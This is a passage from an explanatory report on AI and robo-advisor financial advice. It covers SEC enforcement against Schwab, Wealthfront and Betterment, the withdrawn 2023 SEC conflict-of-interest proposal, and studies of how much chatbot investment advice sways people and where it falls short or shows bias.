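The evidence that emotion explains the banker's effect is weaker. The banker significantly raised emotional trust, meaning how people felt about relying on the adviser, only among those who had been less certain of their own decisions. Accounting for this trust reduced the banker's effect from 7.1 points to 5.9, leaving most of the effect unexplained. Participants also rated their trust after making their decisions, and people who have just followed an adviser may report feeling better about doing so. The measure of trust in the adviser's competence was also poor, because answers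 to its three questions were not very consistent with each other and the researchers dropped one question. The study gives good evidence that a banker's involvement persuades people and fair evidence that they don't expect better advice from it, but it doesn't establish why they are persuaded.

Involving a human does not always have this effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity, after discussing it with ChatGPT, another participant or nobody. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of adviser changed what they decided. The human adviser was a stranger with no expertise, and the question was about personal values. People may respond more to a banker's professional role than to the banker being human.

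### Human review as a trust signal

A company that tells customers "an expert has reviewed this" can expect them to follow its advice more often, whether or not the review improved it. At the savings bank, the bankers' version reversed two of the AI's ten recommendations, correcting one mistake and introducing another.

Whether the added trust helps customers depends on the quality of the advice:

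change in average payoff = extra following × (accuracy × gain when right − (1 − accuracy) × loss when wrong)

Suppose a human reviewer makes customers follow advice 15 percentage points more often, and that customers gain €50 by following correct advice and lose €50 by following wrong advice. If the advice is right 70% of the time, the reviewer's influence gains customers an average of €3 per decision. If it is right 40% of the time, that influence loses them an average of €1.50, so the reviewer makes a bad product more harmful. Yang and colleagues similarly warn about misplaced trust.

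Human oversight is a common safeguard against AI errors, and the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. Oversight that catches few errors can still make customers less wary, and they usually can't tell how thorough it was. A firm could give them a better reason for trust by publishing how often its reviewers change the AI's recommendations and how often those changes turn out to be improvements.

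Truthfully telling customers that a banker made the final decision steers them, but doesn't by itself deceive them. It becomes manipulation if the banker approves everything without reading it, because customers then rely on a check that never took place. It is harder to judge a firm that employs careful reviewers, knows that they don't improve the advice, and keeps them because customers find them comforting. Some customers may consider that comfort worth paying for, as some of Vanguard's clients evidently did, but it gives them no reason to think that a particular recommendation is right.

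Yang and colleagues did not give anyone deliberately bad advice in either experiment, so it is still unknown whether a banker's involvement also makes people less likely to notice errors. The bank's records could provide a first answer, because customers received the same wrong recommendation on two of the ten loans with and without a banker.

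## Robo-advisors that served the provider's interests

The researchers in these experiments almost always gave people advice designed to help them. A commercial provider also has to make money, and it earns more from some portfolios than from others. In June 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, charged three subsidiaries of the brokerage Charles Schwab over a robo-advisor that kept part of clients' portfolios in cash, which benefited Schwab's own bank. The subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million. The SEC also took action against Wealthfront in 2018 and Betterment in 2023, but those cases mainly concerned inaccurate descriptions of a tax service.

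### Schwab's cash allocations

Schwab introduced its robo-advisor, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, in 2015 and advertised it as having no advisory or hidden fees. Each portfolio held a pre-set percentage of its assets in cash. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab moved this cash to an affiliated bank, which lent it out. Schwab kept the difference between the interest on the loans and the interest it paid clients.

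Suppose a client has $50,000 in the service, including $5,000 in cash. If Schwab's bank lends that cash at 3% and pays her 0.5%, Schwab makes $125 a year. That is 0.25% of her account, the same as the median robo-advisor's fee, so a service can earn as much from her without charging an advisory fee.

From March 2015 through November 2018, Schwab's disclosures stated that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash and that the service would seek optimal returns. But the SEC found that Schwab's own analyses showed that, under most market conditions, the cash would cause clients to earn less for the same risk. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), a proposed rule that cites the case, states that Schwab chose the cash levels because they guaranteed its affiliate a certain amount of revenue. Schwab also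 allegedly failed to tell clients that, because they paid no fee, they held more cash than clients of other services.

Schwab settled without admitting or denying any of these findings. The SEC's enforcement director said the cash level "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make", but no court tested that claim, and the SEC later described the conduct as alleged. The $187 million consisted of a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in repaid profits and interest. The subsidiaries also had to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures and marketing.

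Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* puts the payment at $186.5 million and says the product "delivered strong performance aligned with each portfolio's risk profile and asset allocation". This doesn't contradict the SEC's main finding, because a portfolio can perform well for its allocation even when that allocation contains too much cash.

### What the cash could cost a client

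The following figures are an illustration, not Schwab's actual results. A client has $50,000, with 10% in cash, and the cash earns 5 percentage points less than the rest of the portfolio:

$50,000 × 10% × 5% = $250 a year

The missing $250 is twice the median provider's fee on the same account. It somewhat overstates the harm, because cash also makes a portfolio safer, so some of that money would have been compensation for extra risk.

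A fairer comparison is between portfolios with the same risk, as in the SEC's finding. Suppose stocks return 8% with a volatility of 18%, bonds return 4% with a volatility of 5%, cash returns 1%, and stocks and bonds are uncorrelated.

| Portfolio | Volatility | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 60% stocks, 30% bonds, 10% cash | 10.9% | 6.1% |
| 59.5% stocks, 40.5% bonds, no cash | 10.9% | 6.4% |

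The second portfolio is no riskier and earns about $140 more a year on $50,000. Under these assumptions, holding the cash costs the client slightly more than the median fee.

She could hardly notice a cost of this size. Even the full $250 comes to about $21 a month, while the account's value has a monthly standard deviation of about $1,600. Unlike a fee, the cost of holding cash doesn't appear on her statement as a charge, because it is money she never receives. To see it, she would need to compare her account with a similar one that held less cash. In a bad year for both stocks and bonds, holding cash would look like a good decision because it would reduce her losses.

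Schwab's disclosures discussed how much cash clients' portfolios held, but clients didn't know the real reason for it. If the SEC's findings are correct, this was manipulation as well as steering, because clients accepted the allocation after receiving a false explanation of it. Nobody has measured how many would have refused the cash or left the service if they had known the real reason.

### Tax-loss harvesting at Wealthfront and Betterment

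Tax-loss harvesting means selling an investment that has lost value so that the client can deduct the loss, then buying something similar to keep her portfolio nearly unchanged. For example, if a client paid $10,000 for a fund that is now worth $9,000, the service sells it and buys another fund that closely tracks the same market. If she has $1,000 of gains elsewhere, taxed at 15%, the loss saves her $150 this year. Part of that tax is only postponed, because she bought the replacement for $9,000 and will have a larger taxable gain if it recovers.

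US tax rules disallow a loss if an investor buys the same or a "substantially identical" investment within 30 days of the sale, which is called a wash sale. A robo-advisor can easily cause one by accident if it sells a fund to harvest a loss and buys it back a week later to rebalance.

Wealthfront told clients from October 2012 to mid-May 2016 that it monitored all their accounts with the firm to avoid wash sales. The SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018) found that Wealthfront's software did not do this. At least 31% of accounts in its tax-loss harvesting program had some wash sales. But wash sales made up only about 2.3% of the losses Wealthfront harvested from 2014 through 2016, so the false statement probably cost few clients much money. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty, which went to the US Treasury. The case was one of the SEC's first two enforcement actions against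 robo-advisors.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) describes three separate problems with a similar service.

| Problem | Period | Accounts that lost money | Lost tax benefits | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked accounts every other trading day while claiming to check daily | January 2016 to April 2019 | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
| Did not disclose limits on harvesting for clients who combined Betterment's portfolios with another manager's | September 2017 to January 2019 | At least 3,200 | $1.0 million | $310 |
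| Coding errors switched the service off for clients who had turned it on | November 2015 to January 2019 | At least 700 | $1.1 million | $1,570 |

The most widespread problem appears to have done the least harm to each client, though the averages are approximate because they divide the SEC's rounded totals by its account numbers. Betterment had reduced its checks because of constraints on trading volume, without analyzing how this might affect clients. Meanwhile, whenever it harvested a loss, it emailed the client that the service "works hard for you automatically, every day".

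Betterment learned of one coding error from a client's question and of the other, which had lasted almost three years, from an outside investment adviser's inquiry. After that adviser asked about the level of harvesting, Betterment credited about $9,000 to the adviser's clients, but it did not compensate other clients who had lost money because of the undisclosed limits. Its contract let it change the terms without advance notice and left clients to check its website for changes. In July 2018 it added a disclaimer that it did not guarantee how often it would harvest losses, but it did not notify existing clients.

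Betterment agreed to pay a $9 million penalty, to be distributed to affected clients, who had lost an estimated $4 million. Neither Betterment nor Wealthfront admitted or denied the SEC's findings. Both firms settled under a provision against misleading clients that can be violated through negligence, so the SEC didn't need to show that either firm meant to deceive anyone.

### Misstatements and conflicts of interest

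A misstatement is a false or misleadingly incomplete claim about what a service does. A conflict of interest is a provider's reason to prefer something other than what is best for the client. Betterment's claim of daily checks was a misstatement, and the SEC did not find that the firm profited from checking less often. Betterment could have corrected its marketing or started checking daily again. Schwab allegedly had a conflict and also misstated how it set the cash level. An accurate explanation would have corrected the misstatement, but Schwab would still have earned more when clients held more cash.

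Wealthfront's case also involved conflicts of interest, but among the people who promoted the service. The firm paid bloggers about $97,000 for client referrals without the required disclosures, and based the payments on how much each new client deposited. It also retweeted praise from employees, investors in the firm and clients who could earn free services by referring others, without mentioning their financial interests. Readers could easily have taken these posts for independent opinions.

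Investors could have used transaction records to discover that a claim of daily checks was false, but they would have needed a provider's internal analyses to learn why it chose 10% cash instead of 2%. The SEC had access to those analyses, but clients did not.

### Why a cheap, fixed algorithm can still be biased

A robo-advisor applies the same rules to everyone and earns no personal commission, which can make it seem neutral. But its provider decides what those rules are. A simple version of the calculation is

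maximize: expected return − ½ × γ × variance

subject to: cash share ≥ 10%

where γ is the client's risk aversion. The first line serves the client. The second may serve the provider, and the algorithm will carry out both with equal precision. A client could check every step of the arithmetic without finding an error.

The list of funds the algorithm chooses from can have the same effect. Suppose two funds track the same index. One charges 0.05% a year, and the other, which the provider owns, charges 0.25%. If the provider leaves the cheaper fund off the list, the algorithm will pick the expensive one, and a customer with $50,000 invested will pay an extra $100 a year. The provider profits from the omission, much as a chatbot's owner profits when a company pays for a recommendation.

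A provider can also build its own revenue into the objective:

maximize: benefit to the client + weight × revenue to the provider

Giving any weight to the provider's interests can tilt an algorithm's advice. The bias may also be accidental. In an example from the SEC's proposal, an algorithm uses current, lower costs for the firm's own investments but outdated, higher costs for identical ones from competitors, so it would favor the firm's products.

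Robo-advisors apply the provider's choices by default, and people often keep a default even when it doesn't suit them. Low fees offer clients limited protection because the provider still has to earn revenue somewhere. A fee based on a percentage of assets also gives a firm a reason to encourage clients to move money from a workplace pension into the firm's own accounts, even if the pension is cheaper.

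A biased algorithm can affect every client of a firm at once, whereas a biased human adviser affects only his own clients. But the algorithm's bias is easier to detect, because the firm can run it with and without the firm's own revenue in the calculation and compare the portfolios. It can't do that with a human adviser, who may not know how much a commission influences him.

### The 2023 proposal to go beyond disclosure

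On July 26, 2023, the SEC proposed rules that would have required firms to do more than disclose such conflicts. According to JD Supra, the vote was 3–2. The rules would have applied to any "covered technology", meaning an algorithm, model or similar method that

> optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes

Under the proposal, a conflict would have existed whenever such a technology took the firm's interests into account. The firm would have had to determine whether the conflict put its interests ahead of investors' and, if so, eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect (SEC, 2023). It would also have needed written procedures and records. The rules covered interactions with investors generally, so they would have applied to notifications and app designs that prompt people to trade, as well as to explicit advice.

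The SEC argued that disclosure might not work when an algorithm is complex, interacts with investors constantly and adapts to each of them. An accurate disclosure would be long and technical, and it would keep changing. This argument is reasonable for adaptive software but fits Schwab's case poorly. Schwab could have explained in one sentence that it earned money on clients' cash and set the amount they held partly for that reason.

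It is less certain that clients would have acted on that sentence. In the card-guessing experiment, knowing about opposing interests made people more skeptical of a default, but not always skeptical enough, so disclosure probably protects some clients and leaves others with the same bad portfolio.

Commissioner Hester Peirce (2023), in *Through the Looking Glass*, objected that the definition was broad enough to include spreadsheets. She was right, since the SEC itself wrote that it would cover a spreadsheet that used past correlations to optimize recommendations, a method from the 1950s. The SEC replied, in effect, that simple tools would need only simple reviews. It estimated that a firm with simple technology would spend 25 hours on compliance at first and 12.5 hours a year afterward, compared with 350 and 175 hours for one with complex technology. Peirce doubted these estimates and expected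 small firms to give up useful tools. The SEC acknowledged that some firms might drop automated advice because of the cost.

She also asked how a firm could ever test enough to find one conflicted factor among thousands. This is a serious problem for a large machine-learning model, but much less so for a robo-advisor with a dozen funds and a minimum cash level.

Her most fundamental objections were that informed investors can think for themselves and that existing law already allowed the SEC to pursue bad actors. The Schwab settlement supports the second point, since the SEC obtained $187 million without the new rules. But the settlement came more than three and a half years after the alleged violations ended, and it focused on what Schwab failed to disclose. The SEC would have found it much harder to penalize a firm that described the same cash allocation honestly. Uyeda (2023), another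 commissioner, also declined to support the proposal.

In March 2025, Peirce (2025) asked at an SEC roundtable on AI how to avoid rules that stifle innovation, go out of date quickly or overreact to the worst cases. The SEC later withdrew the proposal, along with 13 others. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) gives June 17, 2025, as the effective date and states that the agency does not intend to issue a final version. Any future rule on the subject would require a new proposal. The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group that had objected to "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens", welcomed the decision, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

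### The rules that remain

The withdrawal left older rules in place. Robo-advisors that register as investment advisers have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's interest and not put their own interests first. In announcing the Betterment settlement, the SEC (2023) stressed that robo-advisors have the same obligations as all other investment advisers. Robo-advisors must also avoid misleading clients, keep records and adopt procedures to prevent violations. Betterment, for example, lacked adequate procedures to make its engineers tell compliance staff about algorithm changes.

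A fiduciary can still have conflicts of interest. Depending on the conflict, the law may require a firm to disclose it, reduce it or eliminate it, and firms often rely on disclosure and the client's consent. So a client may have little legal ground for complaint if she accepts a free service after the provider clearly explains how it profits from her cash, even if a paid service would leave her better off.

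Brokers, who carry out trades for customers, follow a different standard called Regulation Best Interest. When they recommend an investment to an ordinary customer, they must act in her best interest and not put their own interests ahead of hers. They must also have procedures to identify conflicts of interest and disclose, reduce or eliminate them. But the regulation applies only to recommendations. If a trading app sends a customer frequent price alerts and she trades more as a result, the broker may earn more without recommending anything. Fraud laws and other brokerage rules still apply, but the duty to act in her best interest may not. The withdrawn proposal would have covered those alerts.

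## General-purpose chatbots as financial advisers

Many people now ask general-purpose chatbots about money without using a robo-advisor. In a spring 2026 Gallup survey, 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used an AI tool such as ChatGPT or Claude (Kemp, *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*). Three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so this is about 14% of all adults. Robo-advisors were among the less common sources (Morga, 2026, *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance*).

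Other estimates differ widely, probably because the surveys ask different questions of different people. Walster and Waters report in *The Early Adopters* that the share of people using a chatbot for financial advice rose from 3% in 2024 to 7% in 2025. In a survey by the comparison site NerdWallet, 26% said they ask chatbots about personal finance (El Issa, *Data*). Among about 1,000 Americans who take online surveys for pay, 48% had used AI for financial advice or information in the previous three months. OpenAI claims that more than 200 million people ask ChatGPT finance-related questions every month, according to The Next Web.

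Few people who ask chatbots for financial advice trust the answers. Only 3% of the American adults in Gallup's survey had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise. Robo-advisors showed the opposite pattern in the German survey, where far more people said they would choose an algorithm than actually used one. Asking a chatbot costs little and commits the user to nothing, so people can do it without much trust.

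A robo-advisor asks every client the same questions and runs the answers through a formula that its provider chose. A chatbot responds to whatever the user types, so the user decides what to ask and which facts to include. The chatbot also has no fixed investment objective, such as the highest expected return at a given level of risk. Its developer trained it to answer questions of every kind, and it can recommend a portfolio without anyone having defined a good one.

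In most cases the chatbot also leaves the user to carry out the advice herself, like an advice-only service, but this is starting to change. The Next Web reports that ChatGPT can now read a user's balances and investments but can't change her accounts. *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026) describes a new feature that lets ChatGPT's agents make purchases. The brokerage Robinhood has gone further and introduced trading agents that run on OpenAI or Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). The research so far mostly concerns chatbots that only give advice.

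### Two recommendations for the same pension

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much the content of an AI's advice changes people's choices. In spring 2024 they recruited 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 whose workplace pensions let them pick their own investments. Each participant divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, using a table of past returns and risks. Participants then saw an AI's recommendation beside their own allocation, which they could revise.

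The researchers had given the same product table to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, 100 times each, and kept each model's most common answer. GPT-4 Turbo's was aggressive and GPT-4o's was conservative. A random half of the participants received the aggressive answer and the rest received the conservative one, without learning which model had produced it. Half of each group also read a short paragraph of reasons for the answer.

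To calculate pass-through across eleven products, Choi and colleagues first place each portfolio on a line between the two recommendations:

position = sum of (a − c) × (p − c) ÷ sum of (a − c)²

Here a, c and p are a product's shares in the aggressive recommendation, the conservative recommendation and the participant's portfolio. Both sums run over all eleven products. The conservative recommendation has a position of 0 and the aggressive one a position of 1. Pass-through is the difference between the two groups' average final positions, adjusted for participants' starting positions. It was 37%, with a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points.

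Suppose one chatbot recommends 40% stocks and another recommends 70%, and the people who consult them hold 50% on average beforehand. With a pass-through of 37%, people move 37% of the way toward the recommendation, so the first group ends up with about 46% in stocks and the second with about 57%. A 30-point difference in recommendations therefore produces an 11-point difference in portfolios. On a $100,000 pension, the second group would hold about $11,000 more in stocks and lose about $3,300 more if stocks fell by 30%.

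The table compares the actual recommendations with what participants did. The levels in the second and third columns follow from the product table and do not account for inflation or fees.

| Outcome | Aggressive advice | Conservative advice | Difference between final portfolios | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 6.0% | 2.9% | +1.2 points | 39% |
| Volatility | 9.6% | 3.3% | +2.1 points | 34% |
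| Share in the two low-risk products | 20% | 40% | −7.7 points | 39% |
| Share in the five high-risk products | 60% | 20% | +13.7 points | 34% |
| Number of products | 7 | 10 | −0.8 | 28% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.54 | 0.61 | +0.01, not significant | None detected |

The advice changed how much risk people took, but there is no sign that either group got a better return for its risk. Even the ranking of the two recommendations by Sharpe ratio is uncertain, because the product table gave no correlations and the researchers assumed they were zero. If every pair of products has a correlation of 0.2 instead, the aggressive portfolio has the higher Sharpe ratio.

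The French cutoff test found the same kind of steering, in which near-identical clients took different amounts of risk because they received different recommendations. The effect here was also specific to the advice each participant saw. After accounting for that advice, Choi and colleagues found no movement toward the recommendation that participants did not receive.

### How people used the advice

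The 37% pass-through reflects most people moving partway toward the AI's recommendation, rather than about a third copying it and the rest ignoring it. Overall, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those who revised moved toward the recommendation, going about halfway on average. They also made changes that the AI had not suggested, which accounted for nearly half of the squared size of a typical revision.

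People often compromise in this way when they take advice from other people, which limits both the harm from bad recommendations and the benefit from good ones. Compromise also makes an override harder to define, because most participants neither fully accepted nor fully rejected the AI's portfolio. Counting only the people who followed it exactly would have missed most of its influence.

Some participants overestimated their first choice. Asked afterward, 27% believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, which was true of only 3%. These overconfident participants changed their portfolios about as much as everyone else, but they closed only 14% of the distance to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the others. Overconfidence may have made them resist the advice, but it is equally possible that they rated their original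 choice highly because they had already decided to stay near it.

The paragraph of reasons had no detectable effect. Pass-through was 41% with reasons and 32% without, a gap that could easily be chance. The effect could also be large, since a rough calculation puts the true difference anywhere from −4 to +22 percentage points. The reasons were brief and the same for every reader of a given recommendation, so the result is weak evidence about a chatbot that answers a user's objections one by one.

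The participants invested an imaginary balance, but their choices affected a real bonus of 500 to 30,000 won (up to about $22), based on a computer simulation of each portfolio's growth until the participant turned 60. People might follow advice less closely with their own savings at stake, and the trouble of placing real trades would probably stop some of them. However, people who ask a chatbot for advice might follow it more closely than these participants, who received it unasked and couldn't discuss it. Both models are also more than two years old, and people's habits with chatbots have changed since then. The 37% is therefore more useful as evidence that the influence is substantial but partial than as an estimate for today's chatbots.

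### Ordinary people's prompts and a simulated lifetime

The Korean participants saw a recommendation that researchers had requested. Real users write their own questions, which are often short and vague. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked each of 1,000 American adults to write three prompts: one describing their finances, one asking for advice on spending and one asking for advice on investing. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third included a dollar amount.

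The researchers then simulated what would happen to people who followed the answers every year from age 22 to 89. One simulated person is 26, earns $68,810 and has $24,380 saved. The simulation picks a prompt from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment, and replaces the respondent's figures with the simulated person's. In this case the respondent is a 25-year-old who wants to "go out more and enjoy my life" without using up savings. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's latest model at the time, recommends an emergency fund, automatic investments of perhaps 15% to 25% of pay, and a separate account for fun. A second model turns this into amounts: $44,378 to spend, $12,445 for diversified stock funds and $5,400 for bonds and cash. The simulation then draws a pay rise and a year of market returns, and the person, now 27, asks again with a different prompt.

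This method measures the advice and what would happen if people followed it, but not whether they would, as Choukhmane and colleagues acknowledge. The simulated people follow the advice fully every year for nearly seven decades. The Korean results are a reason to take this limitation seriously, since people there moved only about halfway toward a single recommendation.

The benchmark is life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how a person should spread spending and risk over a lifetime. Under the usual version, she should save while she earns, keep a reserve for bad years and spend down her savings in retirement. She should hold a diversified stock fund and keep a larger share of her savings in it when she is young, because her future wages are a fairly safe asset. As she ages, fewer of those wages remain, so she should move toward bonds.

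On the broad points, GPT-5.2's advice is closer to the theory than people's own behavior is.

| Measure | What respondents do now | Following the advice every year |
|---|---|---|
| Own any stocks | About two-thirds | Nearly everyone |
| Average equity share | About 30% | About 65% |
| Equity share with age | Flat, or rising until 55 | Falls after about 45 |
| Less than $10,000 saved | More than 20% in every age group | Almost nobody from age 30 |

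Most of the money goes into diversified funds. Many of the simulated people eventually own some individual stocks or assets such as gold and crypto, but only about 2% to 3% of their wealth goes into each.

Most of the improvement comes from following the advice for a lifetime. When the researchers applied the advice once to respondents' actual finances, the average equity share rose by only about 5 percentage points and stock ownership by 5 to 10 percentage points. A person who asks a chatbot one question and does exactly what it recommends would see results much closer to these than to those in the table.

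### Where the advice relies on rules of thumb

The recommendations look less impressive in detail. For savers, 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. For retirees, more than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were at most 4% of savings, in line with a popular rule that retirees can safely withdraw 4% a year. In the life-cycle model, almost nobody should withdraw so little. A retiree who follows the rule is likely to die with a good deal of money she could have spent.

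Choukhmane and colleagues summarize this tendency with a discount factor, the weight that a person gives to next year's well-being relative to this year's. Most people care a little more about the present, so the factor is normally below 1. The saving advice makes sense only for someone with a factor of 1.034. A 30-year-old with that factor would give her well-being at 60 about 2.7 times the weight of her well-being today, because the factor compounds each year. The researchers suggest that a target that is too high might still bring people close to the right amount, since they tend to save less than they are told to. If so, the users who follow the advice most closely would save too much.

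The advice also does little to protect people's spending when they lose a job. Simulated income fell by about half after a layoff, and recommended spending fell by about as much, even though these people had savings for such a loss. Under the life-cycle model, they would have drawn on those savings and hardly cut their spending.

GPT-5.2 differs most from a robo-advisor in rebalancing. It tended to recommend where to put new savings and to leave existing holdings alone, so a portfolio that had drifted stayed that way. Earlier research found that households undo about half of such drift, so for rebalancing, following the chatbot would be worse than what people already do.

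A structured prompt fixes some of these problems. It gave the person's full financial details, stated assumptions about returns and taxes, and told the model to act as a professional adviser. With this prompt, the discount factor dropped to 0.99 and spending became steadier after a job loss, but the portfolios still drifted. Few users would write such a prompt. The results were similar with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra, so they aren't specific to one model.

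Evidence on what users do with such advice is only beginning to appear. Choukhmane and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Moss, Wegner and Zechman, which found that users of an AI-powered investment adviser acted on its recommendations. Users who intervened more had worse results for the risk they took. This resembles the costly overrides in the ten-week experiment, although these users may also differ from the others in other ways.

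### Different advice for different people

A robo-advisor gives the same portfolio to everyone with the same score, but a chatbot's answer also depends on how the user writes. Choukhmane and colleagues ran their simulation separately with prompts from different groups, keeping incomes and market returns the same.

| Source of the prompts | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4.1% lower | Equity share 2.9 points lower |
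| People with lower financial literacy, compared with higher | 4.1% lower | Equity share 1.6 points lower |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | 5.7% lower | Lower recommended saving |

People who know less about money, or have less practice with chatbots, get advice that would leave them poorer. Free advice can therefore widen wealth gaps even when everyone has the same access to it. But having less wealth isn't always a loss, since holding fewer stocks also means taking less risk, and saving less leaves more to spend.

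The gap between men and women could come from what they ask or from how the model treats them. To separate these causes, the researchers took the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". The table shows the percentage-point change in the recommended share in diversified stock funds, compared with prompts written by men and labeled "I am a man".

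| Prompt written by | Labeled "I am a man" | Labeled "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| A man | 0 | −0.54 |
| A woman | −0.96 | −1.50 |

About two-thirds of the 1.50-point gap comes from differences in the prompts. Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, while women wrote more about debt and safe options such as certificates of deposit. The remaining third comes from the model, which recommended less in stocks when the same prompt was labeled as a woman's.

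These effects are on one year's advice, so they can't be treated as shares of the 2.9-point gap in the lifetime simulation. They also measure the response to an explicit statement of gender, and a chatbot might react differently to subtler signs or to information stored from earlier conversations. The labels "I am Black", "I am Asian" and "I am White" made almost no difference, perhaps because developers train their models more strictly against unequal treatment by race than by gender.

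The part that comes from the prompts is not clearly a fault, because a more cautious answer respects a woman's wishes if she asks about safe options because she wants them. The label's effect is harder to defend. Even if women are more cautious on average, that average adds little information about a user who has already described her own situation. The French robo-advisor's lower equity recommendations for women, by contrast, came only from their answers about risk.

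### How much of a client's profile matters

Even when users supply plenty of detail, a chatbot may make little use of it. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on 1,000 invented clients whose age, income, savings and other characteristics varied almost independently. Each model divided every client's money among 20 investment products. To see which characteristics mattered, Ross and Lo then fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the recommendations from them.

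In most of the models, the client's stated tolerance for risk accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Age and time horizon had far less weight, and income had very little. Ross and Lo call this "heuristic collapse". It was weaker in GPT-5.4, the most capable model they tested, than in the older GPT-4o. The answers still seem personal because a model can mention a client's debts and children in its explanation while recommending the same portfolio it would have recommended if she had neither.

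Relying on risk tolerance has some basis. In the textbook formula for how much to hold in stocks, risk aversion is the only personal detail, and robo-advisors also reduce each client to a score. The average human adviser in the Canadian study tailored portfolios only slightly to clients' circumstances. But most robo-advisors build their score from several questions, including some about how much the client can afford to lose. A chatbot that relies on a single word would give an "aggressive" portfolio to a 63-year-old with few savings who considers herself bold. Under US and European rules, an adviser should also take her age and savings into account.

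*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared chatbots with professional advisers. In late 2019 and early 2020, 190 private-banking advisers in Western Europe read descriptions of ten fictional wealthy clients and chose one of seven portfolios for each, from the safest (1) to the riskiest (7). ChatGPT and Gemini later did the same task with a "biased" prompt, which included a human adviser's personal characteristics and investments, and an "unbiased" prompt, which left them out.

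The biased prompt included the adviser's own portfolio to test for projection, in which advisers recommend what they would buy for themselves. Human advisers who owned more stocks had real clients with more stocks, and were more likely to suggest the riskiest portfolios to the fictional clients. Gemini's recommendations also followed the adviser's portfolio when given the biased prompt, but the link disappeared without that information. ChatGPT showed almost no projection with either prompt. Irrelevant facts in a prompt can therefore change one model's advice but not another's, and users have no easy way to know which kind of model they are using.

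ChatGPT and Gemini were both more cautious than the professionals, whose average choice was 3.68. Without the adviser's details, ChatGPT's average was 0.19 steps below the professionals' and Gemini's was 1.15 steps below. Removing the details moved ChatGPT closer to the professionals but Gemini further away, so deleting personal information does not reliably correct biased advice.

This caution is compatible with the American simulation, in which a chatbot's advice would raise the average person's equity share, because ordinary savers hold few stocks and private bankers recommend a lot of them. Baeckström and Matkovskyy treat the difference between the models' advice and the bankers' as a cost to clients, but nobody knows that the bankers were right. In the paper's summary, they put that cost at 1% to 7% of wealth after 20 years. In the introduction, they give a loss of 49,000 for every 100,000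 invested with Gemini's unbiased advice, which would be 7% only if the money had grown sevenfold.

### When one model advises millions

An adviser who leans slightly toward bonds affects a few dozen clients, and another adviser down the street may lean the other way. Suppose 10,000 human advisers each recommend too much or too little in stocks, typically by 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average error across all clients is only about

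10 ÷ √10,000 = 0.1 points

A chatbot with an error of 2 points is far better than the typical adviser in this example. But if it replaces all of them, the errors no longer cancel out, and the average error is 2 points, 20 times as large as before. Each client is better off, but the population as a whole is shifted in one direction. Real advisers have similar training and follow the same fashions, so their errors cancel out less than in this example.

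Chatbots can make people's portfolios more alike, and their use is concentrated enough for this to matter. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, 24% use Gemini and 6% use Claude. Robo-advisors also make portfolios more alike, as Vanguard's did, but each affects only its own clients, and providers disagree widely about what a moderate investor should hold.

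Chatbots can push users in the same direction even when their answers vary widely. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 the same prompt five times, the recommended equity share typically varied with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, twelve times the effect of the gender label. A woman who compared her answer with her brother's couldn't detect that half-point effect. But across 10,000 users, the random variation averages out to less than 0.1 points, while the half-point effect remains.

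Ross and Lo's results suggest that newer tools may make advice more uniform. They compared every pair of clients' portfolios with

similarity = sum of the smaller shares ÷ sum of the larger shares

over all 20 products, so that identical portfolios score 1 and portfolios with nothing in common score 0. GPT-5.4 scored 0.36 on average, which means that roughly 53% of two clients' money was in the same products. When the model had to search the web first, the score rose to 0.43, or about 60% of their money. The likely reason is that searches for different clients turn up the same popular products. The portfolios also became slightly better diversified, so each client may have gained a little from a change that made them all more alike.

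The sums could be large. Suppose ten million people with $50,000 each ask a chatbot how to invest, and an update has lowered its recommended equity share by 5 percentage points. With the Korean pass-through of 37%, each would hold about $925 less in stocks, or $9.25 billion in total. Because people would ask at different times, prices would move much less than in a panic, but people would still end up holding that much less in stocks.

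In the simulations, prompts that mentioned inflation, recession or similar worries led GPT-5.2 to recommend about 2 points less in stocks than other prompts did. That is reasonable advice for one anxious person. But in a crash, millions of people might type the same worry in the same week, and the advice would nudge them all to sell while most robo-advisors would be rebalancing into stocks. This remains a conjecture, because nobody has yet studied how chatbots advised their users during a real crash.

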